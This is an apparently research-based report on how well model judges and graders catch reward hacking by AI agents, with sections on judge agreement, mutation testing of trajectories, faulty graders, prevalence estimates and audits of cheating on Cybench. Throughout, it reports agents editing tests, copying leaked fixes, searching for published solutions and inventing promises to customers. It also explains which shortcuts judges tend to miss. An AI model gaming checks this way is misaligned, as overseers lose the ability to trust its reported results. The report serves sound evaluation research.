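GPT-5.2's score of 45% is therefore lower than a coin toss would get on this mix, but the judge could still be informative if it rarely flagged anything. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved roughly like this. It flagged only hacks, but missed most of them. An evaluator can't derive the false acceptance or false rejection rate from the F1 score alone.

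Reading several conversations together helped the judge because it could compare them. Opus 4.5's score rose by 34 percentage points with groups of ten. Judges were also better at naming the type of hack when most of the group was honest. They could therefore do worse during training, where a successful shortcut may spread until few honest attempts remain.

The judges' explanations show some recurring reasons for missing a hack. Judges often took the user's acceptance of a solution as proof that it was legitimate, even though the user might not have noticed the problem. They were also lenient when an agent admitted that its code was inefficient or that it had used its tools excessively. In other cases, they recognised that the code was poor but called it an ordinary engineering defect. A more specific definition of reward hacking in the prompt did not change this.

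### Agreement between judges and with people

Evaluators sometimes use several judges and trust a verdict if they agree. The three best judges on TRACE agreed in 90.9% of cases, but when Deshpande and colleagues ran one model twice, its verdicts matched in only 90.1% of cases. Switching judges therefore changed the verdict about as often as rerunning the same one. Judges that agree this often may also share many of their mistakes.

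In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) compared model judges with each other and with people. They gave agents three data-modelling tasks, each with a shortcut in the data. In one task, the same users appeared in the training data and the public test data, so an agent could look up a user's typical value instead of predicting the value from the other information. This improved the public score but did not work on a hidden test set of new users. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged 1,258 attempts by seven agents, with access to each agent's actions, final code and scores on both test sets. On average, they classed 57.1% of the attempts as reward hacking.

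The two judges agreed on 93.6% of the attempts. Such a figure can be misleading, because two judges who both accept nearly everything will agree often even if they judge at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa was 0.87 over all tasks, but it was lower on one task where the features were random numbers and the labels were coin flips, so the agents had nothing to learn. Opus 4.6 flagged 11.7% of the attempts on that task, and GPT-5.4 flagged 21.0%. The two models agreed on 86.4% of these attempts, but they would have agreed on 72% by flagging the same shares at random, so kappa was only 0.52.

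The judges disagreed mainly about how large an improvement could be due to luck. The smallest version of the task had 20 public test cases. A model that guesses at random gets at least 13 right about 13% of the time, but an agent that tries 20 unrelated models of this kind has a 94% chance of finding at least one that scores this well. By keeping that model, the agent scores at least 65% without skill or any intention to cheat. Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on the standard. Prasad and colleagues include overfitting through repeated use of the public score.

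To check the labels, Prasad and colleagues chose 31 difficult attempts, especially ones on which the judges had disagreed, and had people annotate them without seeing the judges' verdicts. They excluded six that a person or a judge found unclear. On the remaining 25, each judge matched the human label 19 times (76%). The two judges agreed with each other on 23 of these, and their shared verdict matched the human label on 18 (78%). So on these cases, agreement between the judges was hardly better evidence than a single verdict.

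The 76% shows that judges can agree with each other at a kappa of 0.87 and still make the same errors on the cases where a second opinion would be most useful. The sample was small and chosen to be hard, so the figure does not estimate the judges' general accuracy. It also does not show whether the judges were too strict or too lenient.

Prasad and colleagues found no significant tendency for either judge to favour agents from its own developer. GLM-5.2, a third judge whose developer had no agent in the experiment, classed 59.5% of the attempts as reward hacking, close to the other judges' average.

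### Why the rates differ

The table converts the published results into false acceptance and false rejection rates where possible.

| Study | Task | Source of the true labels | Judge | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor and colleagues, 2026 | Contest problems | Human review of flagged attempts | GPT-5 | 16.7% | 1% |
| Zhong and colleagues, 2025 | Contest problems | Tasks designed to be impossible | Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 | 11–14% | Only an upper limit |
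| Zhong and colleagues, 2025 | Software repair | Tasks designed to be impossible | Claude Sonnet 4 | 50–58% | Only an upper limit |
| Zhong and colleagues, 2025 | Software repair | Tasks designed to be impossible | Claude Opus 4 | 35–43% | Only an upper limit |
| METR, October 2025 | Software and research | Human review | GPT-5 | 13% | 5%, fixed in advance |
| Hall and Thompson, October 2026 | Software and research | METR's labels | Strongest of five | Close to 0% | 5%, fixed in advance |
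| Deshpande and colleagues, January 2026 | Staged coding conversations | Generated, then checked by engineers | GPT-5.2 | Not given (F1 of 45% singly, 63% in groups) | Not given |
| Prasad and colleagues, 2026 | Data modelling | Human labels for 25 hard cases | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | Not given (24% of verdicts wrong) | Not given |

Zhong and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the size of the code base matters, because they used the same judges and prompt for both kinds of task. A larger code base gives a judge more code to check and an agent more opportunities to present a shortcut as a reasonable design choice. But the judges in their study date from 2025, and Hall and Thompson's rerun doesn't show whether newer judges still miss so many shortcuts in large repositories, because it used different transcripts.

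Judges' performance also depends on the kind of shortcut. Deshpande and colleagues distinguish faults of form, such as altered tests, from faults of meaning, such as the use of leaked information, which a judge can recognise only from the context. In the leap-year task, the edited test in submission D is a fault of form, and the copied fix in C is a fault of meaning, because reading a repository's history is normal unless the history contains the answer. Once the judges had detected a hack, they were much better at naming its type if it was a fault of form, scoring between 0.6 and 0.95 out of 1, compared with 0 to 0.4 for faults of meaning. The human reviewers did well on both. These scores cover only hacks the judges had already caught, so they are only indirect evidence about which hacks judges miss.

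Staging can make a shortcut easier or harder to detect. METR warns that when it instructed models to sandbag, the sandbagging was often obvious. The instructions for TRACE, by contrast, specified subtle hacks that develop gradually and take critical thinking to notice. This difference may explain part of the gap between their results.

Natural shortcuts are more realistic, but researchers have to find them first. METR looked for unusual scores, searched for words such as "cheating" and "hack", and used models to classify some transcripts. A subtle hack with an ordinary score could escape all three methods and be left out of the test set. Apart from spot checks, Gabor and colleagues reviewed only attempts that at least one detector had flagged, so a hack that escaped every detector counts as honest work. In both cases, the actual false acceptance rate could be higher than the measured one.

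Impossible tasks avoid this problem because any pass is evidence of cheating, as long as the task really is impossible. Zhong and colleagues checked that the SWE-bench tasks were impossible by running the altered tests on the original repair and on an empty patch. Depending on the kind of alteration, 3.4% or 8.8% of the altered tests let one of these pass, and they removed those tests. They couldn't do the same for LiveCodeBench because it has no standard solutions. If some of its tasks were still solvable, the study counted correct acceptances of honest work as errors.

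Human reviewers also disagree on some cases. The engineers who checked TRACE had an agreement (kappa) of 0.78 on whether a conversation contained a hack. They rejected more of the conversations on subjective topics, such as whether an agent had gamed a limit on code complexity. The remaining conversations are therefore probably ones on which people agree, and real transcripts may be less clear.

The definition of a shortcut can change the results even more than the choice of judge. GPT-5 classed 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's attempts at the contest problems as reward hacking, but the figure rose to 25.3% when Gabor and colleagues counted heuristic solutions as well. A judge that accepts a heuristic solution misses a shortcut under the broader definition, but under the narrower one the mistake would be to flag it, since the attempt was at worst incomplete.

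The agent's rules can also differ from the judge's standard. In the data-modelling tasks, the public test file contained the correct answers, and the agents' instructions prohibited using them for any part of the solution. Agents on the coin-flip task often used them anyway to compare models. The judges had instructions not to count this as reward hacking unless it affected the submitted solution, so an attempt could break the agent's rules and still have the true label "not reward hacking".

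### Which honest work gets flagged

These studies provide less information about false rejections than about missed shortcuts. Hall and Thompson, like METR, fixed the false rejection rate at 5% and measured how many hacks the judges caught at that rate. Zhong and colleagues ran their judges on attempts at the original, solvable tasks. They read some of the flagged transcripts and found real cheating in most of them, so the share of flagged attempts is only an upper limit on the false rejection rate.

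The 5% rate was also measured on an easier problem than most evaluators face. METR's main tests compared reward hacking with transcripts that reviewers had found entirely benign. The tests left out transcripts with other questionable behaviour, such as giving up early or trying every possible key to break a cipher. In practice, a judge must judge these too, and it is probably more likely to flag honest but unusual solutions than routine ones.

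The contest problems show what a judge may mistake for a shortcut. GPT-5 called one legitimate solution heuristic because it contained an adjustable parameter. In two other attempts, the agent calculated the correct answer and then wrote code to print it with the exact number of decimal places the test required. GPT-5 flagged both. Gabor and colleagues consider these borderline cases because the agent fitted the formatting to the tests but calculated the answer honestly. A submission to the leap-year task could look similar if it applied the full Gregorian rule and then added code to print dates in the test file's format.

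Claude Opus 4.5 wrote many of the honest conversations in TRACE to resemble a particular hack without containing it. The three best judges all wrongly flagged the same 3.5% of the honest conversations, so requiring all three to agree before flagging a conversation would not have prevented these errors.

Automatic checks reject honest work too. Gabor and colleagues also ran hidden tests on each solution. Of the 14 attempts that passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test, seven were reward hacks and three were heuristic solutions. The other four were honest, but three used a method that was too slow and one overlooked a special case. Each honest solution failed only one hidden test, but some hacks also passed many of the hidden tests, so the number of failures does not reliably distinguish honest solutions from hacks.

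A check for edited files caused similar errors. Google's Gemini deleted the test script in at least five attempts, but only after its solution had passed, apparently while cleaning up its own temporary files. The deletion was undesirable and an evaluator might want to know about it, but it did not help the agent pass. A judge can tell this by reading the order of events, which a program cannot determine by only comparing the files before and after the attempt.

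Even a judge with a low false rejection rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections if honest attempts are much more common than shortcuts. OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so three in five flags were wrong. Someone would have to read every flagged transcript to find the real catches. METR considers judges like these useful if people have time to review some false alarms, but thinks they need considerable improvement for settings that can tolerate very few.

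## Can mutation testing measure how good a judge is?

Natural shortcuts are scarce and hard to label, which limits how well researchers can measure a judge's errors. Software testers have a similar problem, because they don't have a list of the bugs their tests should catch. In mutation testing, they plant faults in a program and count how many the tests catch. Researchers have begun to test judges the same way.

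### Planting faults in a program

Mutation testing goes back to *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978). The tester starts with a program that passes its tests and makes many copies, called *mutants*, each with one small change, such as a different constant or a deleted condition. The tester then runs the tests on every mutant. If any test fails, the suite has detected the mutant, or "killed" it. Otherwise the mutant survives.

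mutation score = detected mutants / all mutants

One example is Submission A, the honest fix in the leap-year task. Its function treats a year as a leap year if `year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)`, where `%` gives the remainder after division. The tests check 28 February in 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024.

| Change to the rule | Result of the four tests |
|---|---|
| Drop the exception for century years | Fails for 1900 |
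| Drop the exception for years divisible by 400 | Fails for 2000 |
| Drop the requirement of divisibility by 4 | Fails for 2023 |
| Replace 400 with 500 | Passes all four |
| Replace 400 with 16 | Passes all four |

The tests detect three of the five mutants, a score of 60%. The mutant with 500 reveals a gap in the tests, because it gives the wrong answer for 2400, a year they don't check. The mutant with 16 is correct, because a century year is divisible by 16 exactly when it is divisible by 400, so no test can detect it.

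### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

A mutation score is informative only if tests that detect mutants also detect real bugs. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) set out two assumptions that would make this true. The *competent programmer hypothesis* is that a program is either correct or close to a correct one. The *coupling effect* is that tests which detect small faults also tend to detect larger ones.

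Budd and colleagues proved a version of the coupling effect for decision tables, simple programs that match combinations of yes-or-no conditions to actions. If no two rules in a table prescribe the same set of actions, tests that detect certain one-entry changes to the table also detect every other table with the same conditions and actions. Without this restriction, the result can fail. They give an example of two tables that treat one input differently but agree on a set of tests that detects all the mutants of the first.

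For ordinary programs, researchers can test whether mutants are a good substitute for real faults. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 real faults from five Java programs and generated 230,000 mutants. They compared test suites that differed in only one test, which exposed the real fault. If mutants are good substitutes, adding that test should also raise the mutation score, and it did for 73% of the faults.

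This effect arises partly because a new test may run more of the program. The mutation score rose in 94% of comparisons where the new test ran additional code, but in only 59% where it did not. In a separate experiment with automatically generated tests, Just and colleagues controlled for coverage and found that suites that caught the real fault still tended to detect more mutants.

For the other 95 faults, the test that exposed the fault detected no additional mutants. Just and colleagues concluded that stronger or new kinds of mutation could represent 32 of these, but they found no suitable kind for the other 63. Andrews (2005) found that automatically generated mutants were similar to real faults, but that faults people planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones.

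### Mutants that are not faults

An *equivalent mutant* behaves like the original program on every input. Changing 400 to 16 in the leap-year rule produces one. Counting it as a miss makes the tests look weaker than they are, and excluding it raises the example's score from 60% to 75%. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 5–20% of generated mutants are equivalent.

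No algorithm can identify every equivalent mutant. Budd and colleagues show why with a decision table in which a rule requires condition 1 and ignores condition 2, while its mutant requires both. The two are equivalent exactly when condition 1 always implies condition 2. Suppose the input is a number n, condition 1 is that n is a whole number, and condition 2 is that some other program is still running after n steps. The mutant is then equivalent exactly when that program never stops, so identifying every equivalent mutant would require solving the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

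For the same reason, no automatic method can always produce tests that detect every non-equivalent mutant. If one existed, a tester could run a program and its mutant on those tests and conclude that the two programs were equivalent if all their outputs matched.

### From programs to trajectories

To apply the method to a judge, an evaluator changes the trajectory instead of the program:

1. Choose a trajectory in which an agent used the intended method and passed the outcome check.
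2. Change one step so that the method becomes a shortcut but the attempt still passes.
3. Run the edited commands again, so that the tool outputs match them.
4. Show the judge the original and the mutant separately, and compare its verdicts.
5. Make harmless variants as well, which change the trajectory but not the legitimacy of the method. Every flag on one of these is a false rejection.

The table applies this to submission A, with invented verdicts.

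| Change to the trajectory of A | Shortcut? | Invented verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Accepted |
| Opens the maintainers' later fix before writing the same code | Yes | Flagged |
| Submits a table of the tested dates | Yes | Flagged |
| Changes the expected answer for 1900 and leaves the function alone | Yes | Flagged |
| Reads the fix in a newer copy of the library before writing the same code | Yes | Accepted |
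| Opens an unrelated commit from before the base commit | No | Flagged |
| Writes 16 instead of 400 in the rule | No | Accepted |
| Runs the tests a second time | No | Accepted |
| Reads the test file without editing it | No | Accepted |

The judge detects three of the four mutants, for a mutation score of 75%, and flags one of the four harmless variants. It correctly flags an agent that opens the fix in the repository's history, but it also flags one that opens an unrelated old commit, and it accepts one that finds the fix elsewhere. It may be flagging any use of the history without checking what the agent read.

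Trajectories can have equivalent mutants too. Suppose the evaluator inserts the command that opens the later fix at a point after the agent has written its final code. This violates a rule against any access to later commits, but not a rule against getting help from them. Since no agent produced the edited trajectory, rerunning an agent can't settle whether the answer depended on the commit. The evaluator has to label the mutant by a rule, so the score measures how well the judge applies that rule, not whether the rule is good.

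### A judge of refund procedures

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested judges this way on a simulated support desk. A scripted agent verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy and checks eligibility. It then refunds the authorised amount or passes the case to a person, and replies to the customer. The desk's software issues a refund even if the agent skipped the eligibility check, so the agent can break the procedure and still reach the right result.

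Mohammadi produced 400 trajectories. Of these, 100 were clean and 300 contained one planted fault each, with 50 trajectories for each of six kinds of fault. After every edit, the software replayed the agent's calls to get real tool outputs.

Five judges each assessed all the trajectories, producing 2,000 verdicts in total. The first was a program with eight fixed rules. The second was the language model Qwen2.5 14B, which read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. The third and fourth used the same model to judge full trajectories, with instructions to check each step. The third judged in a single pass, and the fourth took a majority vote over three samples. The fifth was the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which judged full trajectories in a single pass.

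The table compares the two single-pass judges that used Qwen2.5 14B.

| Planted fault | Correct refund or escalation? | Reply changed? | Flagged by the reply-only judge | Flagged by the step-checking judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | Yes | No | 34% | 100% |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | Yes | No | 34% | 100% |
| Issues a refund without checking eligibility | In half the runs | No | 74% | 100% |
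| Refunds an unauthorised amount | No | No | 76% | 100% |
| Stops before resolving the case | No | Yes | 100% | 96% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | Yes | 50% | 18% |
| None (clean runs) | Yes | No | 33% | 0% |

The reply-only judge appears to catch 34–76% of the faults in the first four rows. It can't have detected any of them, because the request and reply are the same as in the clean run. It flagged these mutants only because it also flagged their clean originals. For example, it flagged 13 of 17 clean runs that ended in a full refund. Mohammadi therefore measures *paired discrimination*:

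Δ = share of mutants flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

For these four faults, Δ is 0 for the reply-only judge and 1 for the step-checking judge. The overall results show how misleading the mutation score can be without this comparison:

| Judge | Mutation score | Clean runs flagged | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight fixed rules | 67% | 0% | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, reply only | 61% | 33% | 0.16 |
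| Qwen2.5 14B, every step | 86% | 0% | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, every step, majority of three | 84% | 1% | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, every step | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |

Llama has the highest mutation score because it flagged 397 of the 400 trajectories. Its verdicts carry almost no information about whether a run was faulty.

The step-checking judge has a serious weakness of its own, since it missed 41 of the 50 invented promises. In one run, the agent told the customer that it had cancelled a subscription, which the record didn't mention. The judge checked all six steps, found them correct and accepted the run with a stated confidence of 92%. The majority vote didn't help, because for most of the missed promises, none of the three samples had flagged the run.

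Even the 18% detection rate depends on the wording of the invented sentences. Mohammadi used only four to build all fifty mutants. The judge flagged the one about a voucher in all eight runs, but flagged the other three only once in 42 runs combined. The fifty mutants are therefore far from fifty independent tests, and different sentences could have given a very different rate.

A further experiment separated the effects of the judge's evidence and instructions. When the judge saw every step but had to assess only the reply, Δ on the first four faults fell from 1.00 to 0.69. The judge still flagged every refund made without an eligibility check or for the wrong amount, but only 6 of the 50 repeated order lookups. Mohammadi also reran the reply-only judge with the same model and input, but on newer software for running the model. Its detection rates on the four invisible faults fell from 34–76%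 to 20–26%, while Δ remained at zero.

Both models date from 2024 and are small, so most of these rates are weak evidence about current judges. The exception is the zero for invisible faults, which holds on average for any judge that receives only the request and reply. The clean set is also too small to establish that the step-checking judge rarely rejects honest work. It flagged none of the 100 clean runs, but its actual rate of false rejections could still be as high as 3.6%.

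### A judge with no single right answer

Mutation testing is especially attractive for tasks without a unique correct solution, because it is often easier to make a good answer worse than to define the best one. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (Delcourt, Ben Chaaben et al., 2026) studied judges of class diagrams, which show a software system's main concepts, their properties and the relationships between them. The judges had to list the ways a diagram failed to match a written description.

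Delcourt and colleagues created 547 mutants from 50 pairs of diagrams and descriptions, using 11 kinds of change, such as removing a class, reversing a relationship or adding a concept from an unrelated domain. Three language models, each with two prompts, produced 3,282 judgements. A separate program counted a mutant as detected if at least one of the judge's complaints was close enough in meaning to a description of the planted defect.

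The judges detected 82.4% of the mutants, but the rate varied with the kind of defect. They caught 97.8% of the properties from unrelated domains and only 62.3% of the missing properties. An evaluator could therefore raise the overall score by including more mutants that are easy to detect.

To test whether the mutation score identifies good judges, Delcourt and colleagues also had people review the judges' complaints about ten unaltered diagrams. The reviewers initially agreed on only 65% of the 428 complaints, and another person settled the rest.

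| Model | Mutants detected | Complaints that reviewers found valid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87.1% | 63.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 86.6% | 35.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 73.4% | 31.6% |

The same model and the same prompt did best on both measures. The measures ordered 11 of the 15 pairs of judges the same way, and their correlation was 0.62. But with only six judges, a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance.

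GPT-5 mini detected nearly as many mutants as GPT-5.3-Codex, but almost two-thirds of its complaints were invalid. A judge that complains more has more chances to match the planted defect. Checking whether the judge makes the same complaint about the original diagram, as in Mohammadi's paired comparison, would remove some of this advantage.

Some of the mutants may not have been defective. Delcourt and colleagues inspected 79 difficult cases and found 10 in which the change did little harm to the diagram. They kept these mutants in the set, so a judge that reasonably accepted them lost points.

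### Faults in the grader

Outcome checks are software too, and evaluators can plant faults in them to test their own quality controls. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) did this for τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. The τ-bench grader resets the database and runs a reference solution to get the correct final state, then compares that state with the one the agent left.

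Chen wrote eight checks for such a grader. Five test whether grading disturbs anything, for example whether grading the same attempt twice gives the same verdict. The other three use cases where the correct verdict is known, such as an agent that does nothing and should fail. Chen then planted seven classes of defect, including a grader that passes every attempt, one that ignores the database and one whose verdict depends on the order of the attempts. Chen ran the checks on two τ-bench domains and an artificial one. They caught 54 of the 57 planted defects that measurably changed the grader's behavior.

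The three misses were the same defect in each domain. The grader suppressed an internal error that one check needed to detect, so the check recorded "not applicable" instead of a failure.

The audit also concerned a real fault. τ-bench's grader does not restore the agent's database after carrying out the reference solution. Its verdict is still correct, and τ-bench's own software never reads the database again. But Chen's evaluation software graded each attempt a second time after the session ended. By then the database contained the reference solution, so the grader compared the reference solution with itself, and an agent that only said goodbye would pass the database check.

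Chen corrected the results by replaying the agents' recorded actions on a clean database. The number of attempts that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883 out of 4,320, and the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The fault had also distorted the agents' ranking. After the correction, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place to third and Qwen3.7-Plus rose from second to first, though its lead over the new runner-up was within the margin of error.

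Chen says the unsafe side effect was in τ-bench, but the second reading was in Chen's own software. The results therefore don't show that scores from τ-bench's standard software are inflated.

Fixing known defects in a checking system may do little to improve the rest of it. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) examines a program that checks published results against their evidence files. An outside engineer had fooled an earlier version with a file that contained only the word "null". Because the program found nothing to compare, it detected no mismatch and accepted a false number.

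Hill then disabled the corrected program's 112 reasons for refusal one at a time. In 75 cases, no test failed. The tests therefore covered only 37 of the reasons, and repairing four more defects and adding tests for them did not increase that number. Coverage improved substantially only after Hill wrote tests for the individual reasons. By the same logic, an evaluator who tests a judge only on its past mistakes may learn little about the rest of its instructions.

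### Checks that cannot fail

In Chen's evaluation, the expected result and the measured result had become the same thing. Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, studied a subtler form of this problem in an air traffic simulator. Aircraft waiting to land fly a racetrack-shaped path called a holding pattern, whose width is twice the aircraft's turning radius. A mutant reduced the aircraft's speed from 230 to 200 knots. The radius varies with the square of the speed, so the pattern shrank by about 24%:

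(200 / 230)² ≈ 0.76

The mutant passed even though the test allowed a deviation of only 6%, because the test calculated the expected width with the simulator's own function. That calculation used the aircraft's actual, incorrect speed, so the expected width shrank along with the real one.

A leap-year test would have the same flaw if it used the submitted function to decide whether 1900 was a leap year, then checked that the next day was consistent with that result. It would run the faulty code and examine the output but could never detect the error.

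Canedo identified four ways the code under test can influence a check. It can supply the expected value, the permitted deviation, the conditions under which the test calculates the expected value, or the scenario itself. In the holding-pattern test, the third weakened the test most. When Canedo based the expected width on the published speed, the test detected 8 more of the 46 mutants. Canedo also took a sound test of another part of the simulator and made its expected value depend on the code. That test then missed 4 of the 19 mutants, all of which it had previously caught. These figures come from one system, but removing the dependence from one test and adding it to another provides good evidence that it caused the misses.

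Mutation testing can also show whether a model judge takes its standard from the agent's own justification. The evaluator changes the method in the trajectory and changes the agent's explanation to match. If the judge accepts every faulty version that comes with a matching explanation, it is adjusting its standard to fit the explanation.

### Faults that an agent looks for

A high mutation score is weaker evidence of quality for a judge than for a test suite, because the competent programmer hypothesis may not hold for agents. The hypothesis is that programmers try to write correct code and usually make only small mistakes. An agent trained to pass a check may instead find methods the check overlooks, including ones that look nothing like an honest attempt with a small change.

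Kiele and colleagues measured how much it matters whether faults are planted with knowledge of the tests. They asked language models to add subtle bugs to 164 short Python functions. A bug counted as a success if the function containing it passed the ordinary tests but failed a much larger hidden suite.

| Source of the mutants | Successful mutants |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 4.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, without the tests | 12.2% |
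| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the tests | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, without the tests at first but with feedback and up to two retries | 83.5% |

A test suite that catches nearly all rule-based mutants can therefore be easy to evade on purpose. The last row suggests that a few rounds of feedback can largely replace access to the tests. The feedback in this experiment included the input that had exposed the bug, so it was more informative than a reward for passing, but agents in training get many more attempts.

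Even among known faults, the average depends on the mix. If v₁, v₂, … are the shares of each kind of shortcut in practice and d₁, d₂, … are the judge's detection rates for them, then

overall detection rate = v₁d₁ + v₂d₂ + …

The step-checking judge's 86% detection rate gives equal weight to each of the six faults in Mohammadi's set. If every faulty run instead contained an invented promise like those in the set, the rate would be 18%. Rewarding agents for passing the judge can shift the mix of faults in this direction, because it favours the shortcuts that the judge misses. The score also leaves out any kind of shortcut that nobody thought to plant, and the judge's detection rate for those is unknown.

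The coupling effect is also uncertain for judges. Mohammadi had Qwen2.5 14B run the support desk itself in 60 episodes. The fixed rules and a check of the outcome identified 13 faulty episodes, all of which ended too early. In the later experiment, the step-checking judge caught 44 of the 50 planted early stops but only 6 of these 13 natural ones. In the seven it missed, the agent had stopped after looking up the order and written a reply that sounded like a resolution. The planted early stops always ended with a message that the agent was still looking into it. The natural sample is small, but the judge evidently missed faults closely related to one it usually caught.

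Interpreting a low score doesn't require either assumption. If a judge accepts a trajectory in which the agent plainly breaks the rules, that is a false acceptance, even if no real agent would behave in exactly that way. The evaluator only has to confirm that the mutant is a shortcut and that the judge received the evidence of it. Repeated false acceptances are decisive evidence against relying on the judge to detect that kind of shortcut.

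If agents have no incentive to evade a judge, one with a low score could still do well in ordinary use, because planted faults can be harder to detect than real ones, as Andrews found for those made by hand. When agents do have an incentive, the low score still matters, because an agent needs only one kind of shortcut that the judge accepts. Mohammadi's step-checking judge is unsuitable for checking what agents promise customers, even though nobody knows how often real agents invent such promises.

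## What do a judge's errors do to a reported score?

A judge's errors distort a score more or less depending on how common shortcuts are. Let p be the prevalence of shortcuts among the attempts that pass the outcome check, a the judge's false acceptance rate and r its false rejection rate. Every passing attempt then belongs to one of four groups:

| | Judge accepts | Judge flags |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | pa | p(1 − a) |
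| Intended method | (1 − p)(1 − r) | (1 − p)r |

An evaluator who trusts the judge counts every accepted attempt as genuine. The share of these that are really shortcuts is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − r))

Similarly, the share of flags that are false alarms is (1 − p)r / ((1 − p)r + p(1 − a)). The table works through three cases, with invented error rates in the range that researchers have measured:

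| Prevalence p | False acceptance a | False rejection r | Shortcuts among accepted attempts | False alarms among flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 5% | 2.3% | 36% |
| 37.1% | 50% | 5% | 23.7% | 14% |
| 1% | 20% | 5% | 0.2% | 86% |

If 100 of 1,000 passing attempts are shortcuts, a judge that catches 80% of shortcuts and wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts will accept 20 shortcuts and 855 honest attempts, so 20 of the 875 accepted attempts are shortcuts. If only 10 of the 1,000 are shortcuts, the judge catches 8 of them but also flags about 50 honest attempts, so most of its flags are wrong even though its error rates are the same.

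On one cybersecurity benchmark, agents passed 41.5% of the tasks, but 37.1% of those passes used shortcuts. Without them, the score would be 26.1%. A judge that missed half of the shortcuts and flagged 5% of the honest passes would give a score of 32.5%, removing a little over half of the inflation.

The two kinds of error can also cancel out. If 20 of 100 passing attempts are shortcuts, a judge with the 20% and 5% error rates wrongly accepts four shortcuts and wrongly rejects four legitimate solutions. The corrected score is right, although four of the 80 accepted attempts are shortcuts. For an agent that takes shortcuts at a different rate, the same judge's corrected score would be wrong on average.

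### Estimating how common shortcuts are

An evaluator who knows a and r can estimate prevalence from the flag rate f, the share of attempts that the judge flags. Flags come from detected shortcuts and from false alarms:

f = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)r = r + p(1 − a − r)

Solving for p gives the corrected prevalence:

p = (f − r) / (1 − a − r)

Epidemiologists use the same correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. In the 10% case, the judge flags 12.5% of the attempts, so the corrected rate is (12.5 − 5) / 75 = 10%.

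So a judge can provide a good estimate of the rate even though more than a third of its flags are wrong, because the correction only requires knowing how many verdicts of each kind are wrong on average. That isn't enough to certify a single attempt, which requires knowing whether that attempt's verdict is wrong. In this case, an accepted attempt still has a 2.3% chance of being a shortcut, and a batch of 30 accepted attempts has about an even chance of containing at least one. Hall and Thompson drew the same distinction for the judges they tested.

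The correction fails if the judge can't distinguish shortcuts from honest work. Its denominator, 1 − a − r, corresponds to Mohammadi's paired discrimination, which is the flag rate for shortcuts minus the flag rate for honest work. For a judge that flags almost everything, such as Llama 3.1 8B, this difference is close to zero, and dividing by it produces meaningless estimates.

The prevalence estimate also becomes unreliable when shortcuts are rare. At a prevalence of 1%, the flag rate is 5.75%, most of it false alarms. If the false rejection rate is actually 4% instead of the assumed 5%, the same flag rate implies a prevalence of 2.3%. If it is 6%, the estimate is negative. Sampling error with 1,000 attempts adds a margin of about two percentage points, twice the prevalence. The same one-point error in the false rejection rate matters much less in the 37.1% case, where it changes the estimate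 by about 1.4 points.

Comparing agents requires checking the judge's miss rate separately for each one, because that rate depends on the kinds of shortcut the agent takes. Suppose a judge flags 12.5% of each of two agents' attempts and wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts. If it misses 10% of the first agent's blatant shortcuts and 50% of the second agent's subtle ones, the first agent took shortcuts in about 8.8% of its attempts and the second in about 16.7%.

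### Three audits of Cybench

Published estimates of prevalence can differ greatly, even for the same benchmark. Cybench is a benchmark of capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles where the agent must find a secret string (the flag). The challenges come from past competitions, and participants have published solutions to many of them.

Hamin and Edelman report that agents solved a task by cheating in at least 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues used Meerkat, a system that groups similar trajectories and has an agent search them for violations, and found cheating in 3.4% of successful runs. In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode tested 22 models on Cybench's 23 medium-difficulty challenges and found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs.

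| | CAISI | Stein and colleagues | Kouremetis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 4 | 16 | 78 |
| Denominator | All runs | 464 successful runs | 210 successful runs |
| Rate | 0.3% | 3.4% | 37.1% |
| What counts | Cheating that led directly to the solution | Cheating confirmed by hand | Any success with a cheating attempt in the run |
| Models with cases | 2 | 4 | 21 of 22, including failed attempts |

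Part of the gap comes from the different denominators. The 78 successes with cheating were 15.4% of all 506 runs. That is about 50 times CAISI's rate, while the published percentages differ by a factor of 124.

The definitions of cheating also differ. Kouremetis and colleagues count a web search for the name of the challenge or the competition as cheating, even if the agent finds no solution. Their 78 cases may therefore include runs in which the agent searched, found nothing useful and then solved the challenge on its own. CAISI counted only cheating that produced the solution, and noted that failed attempts were much more common. For example, every model in its analysis of flag guessing tried to guess a flag on at least one task, but none succeeded.

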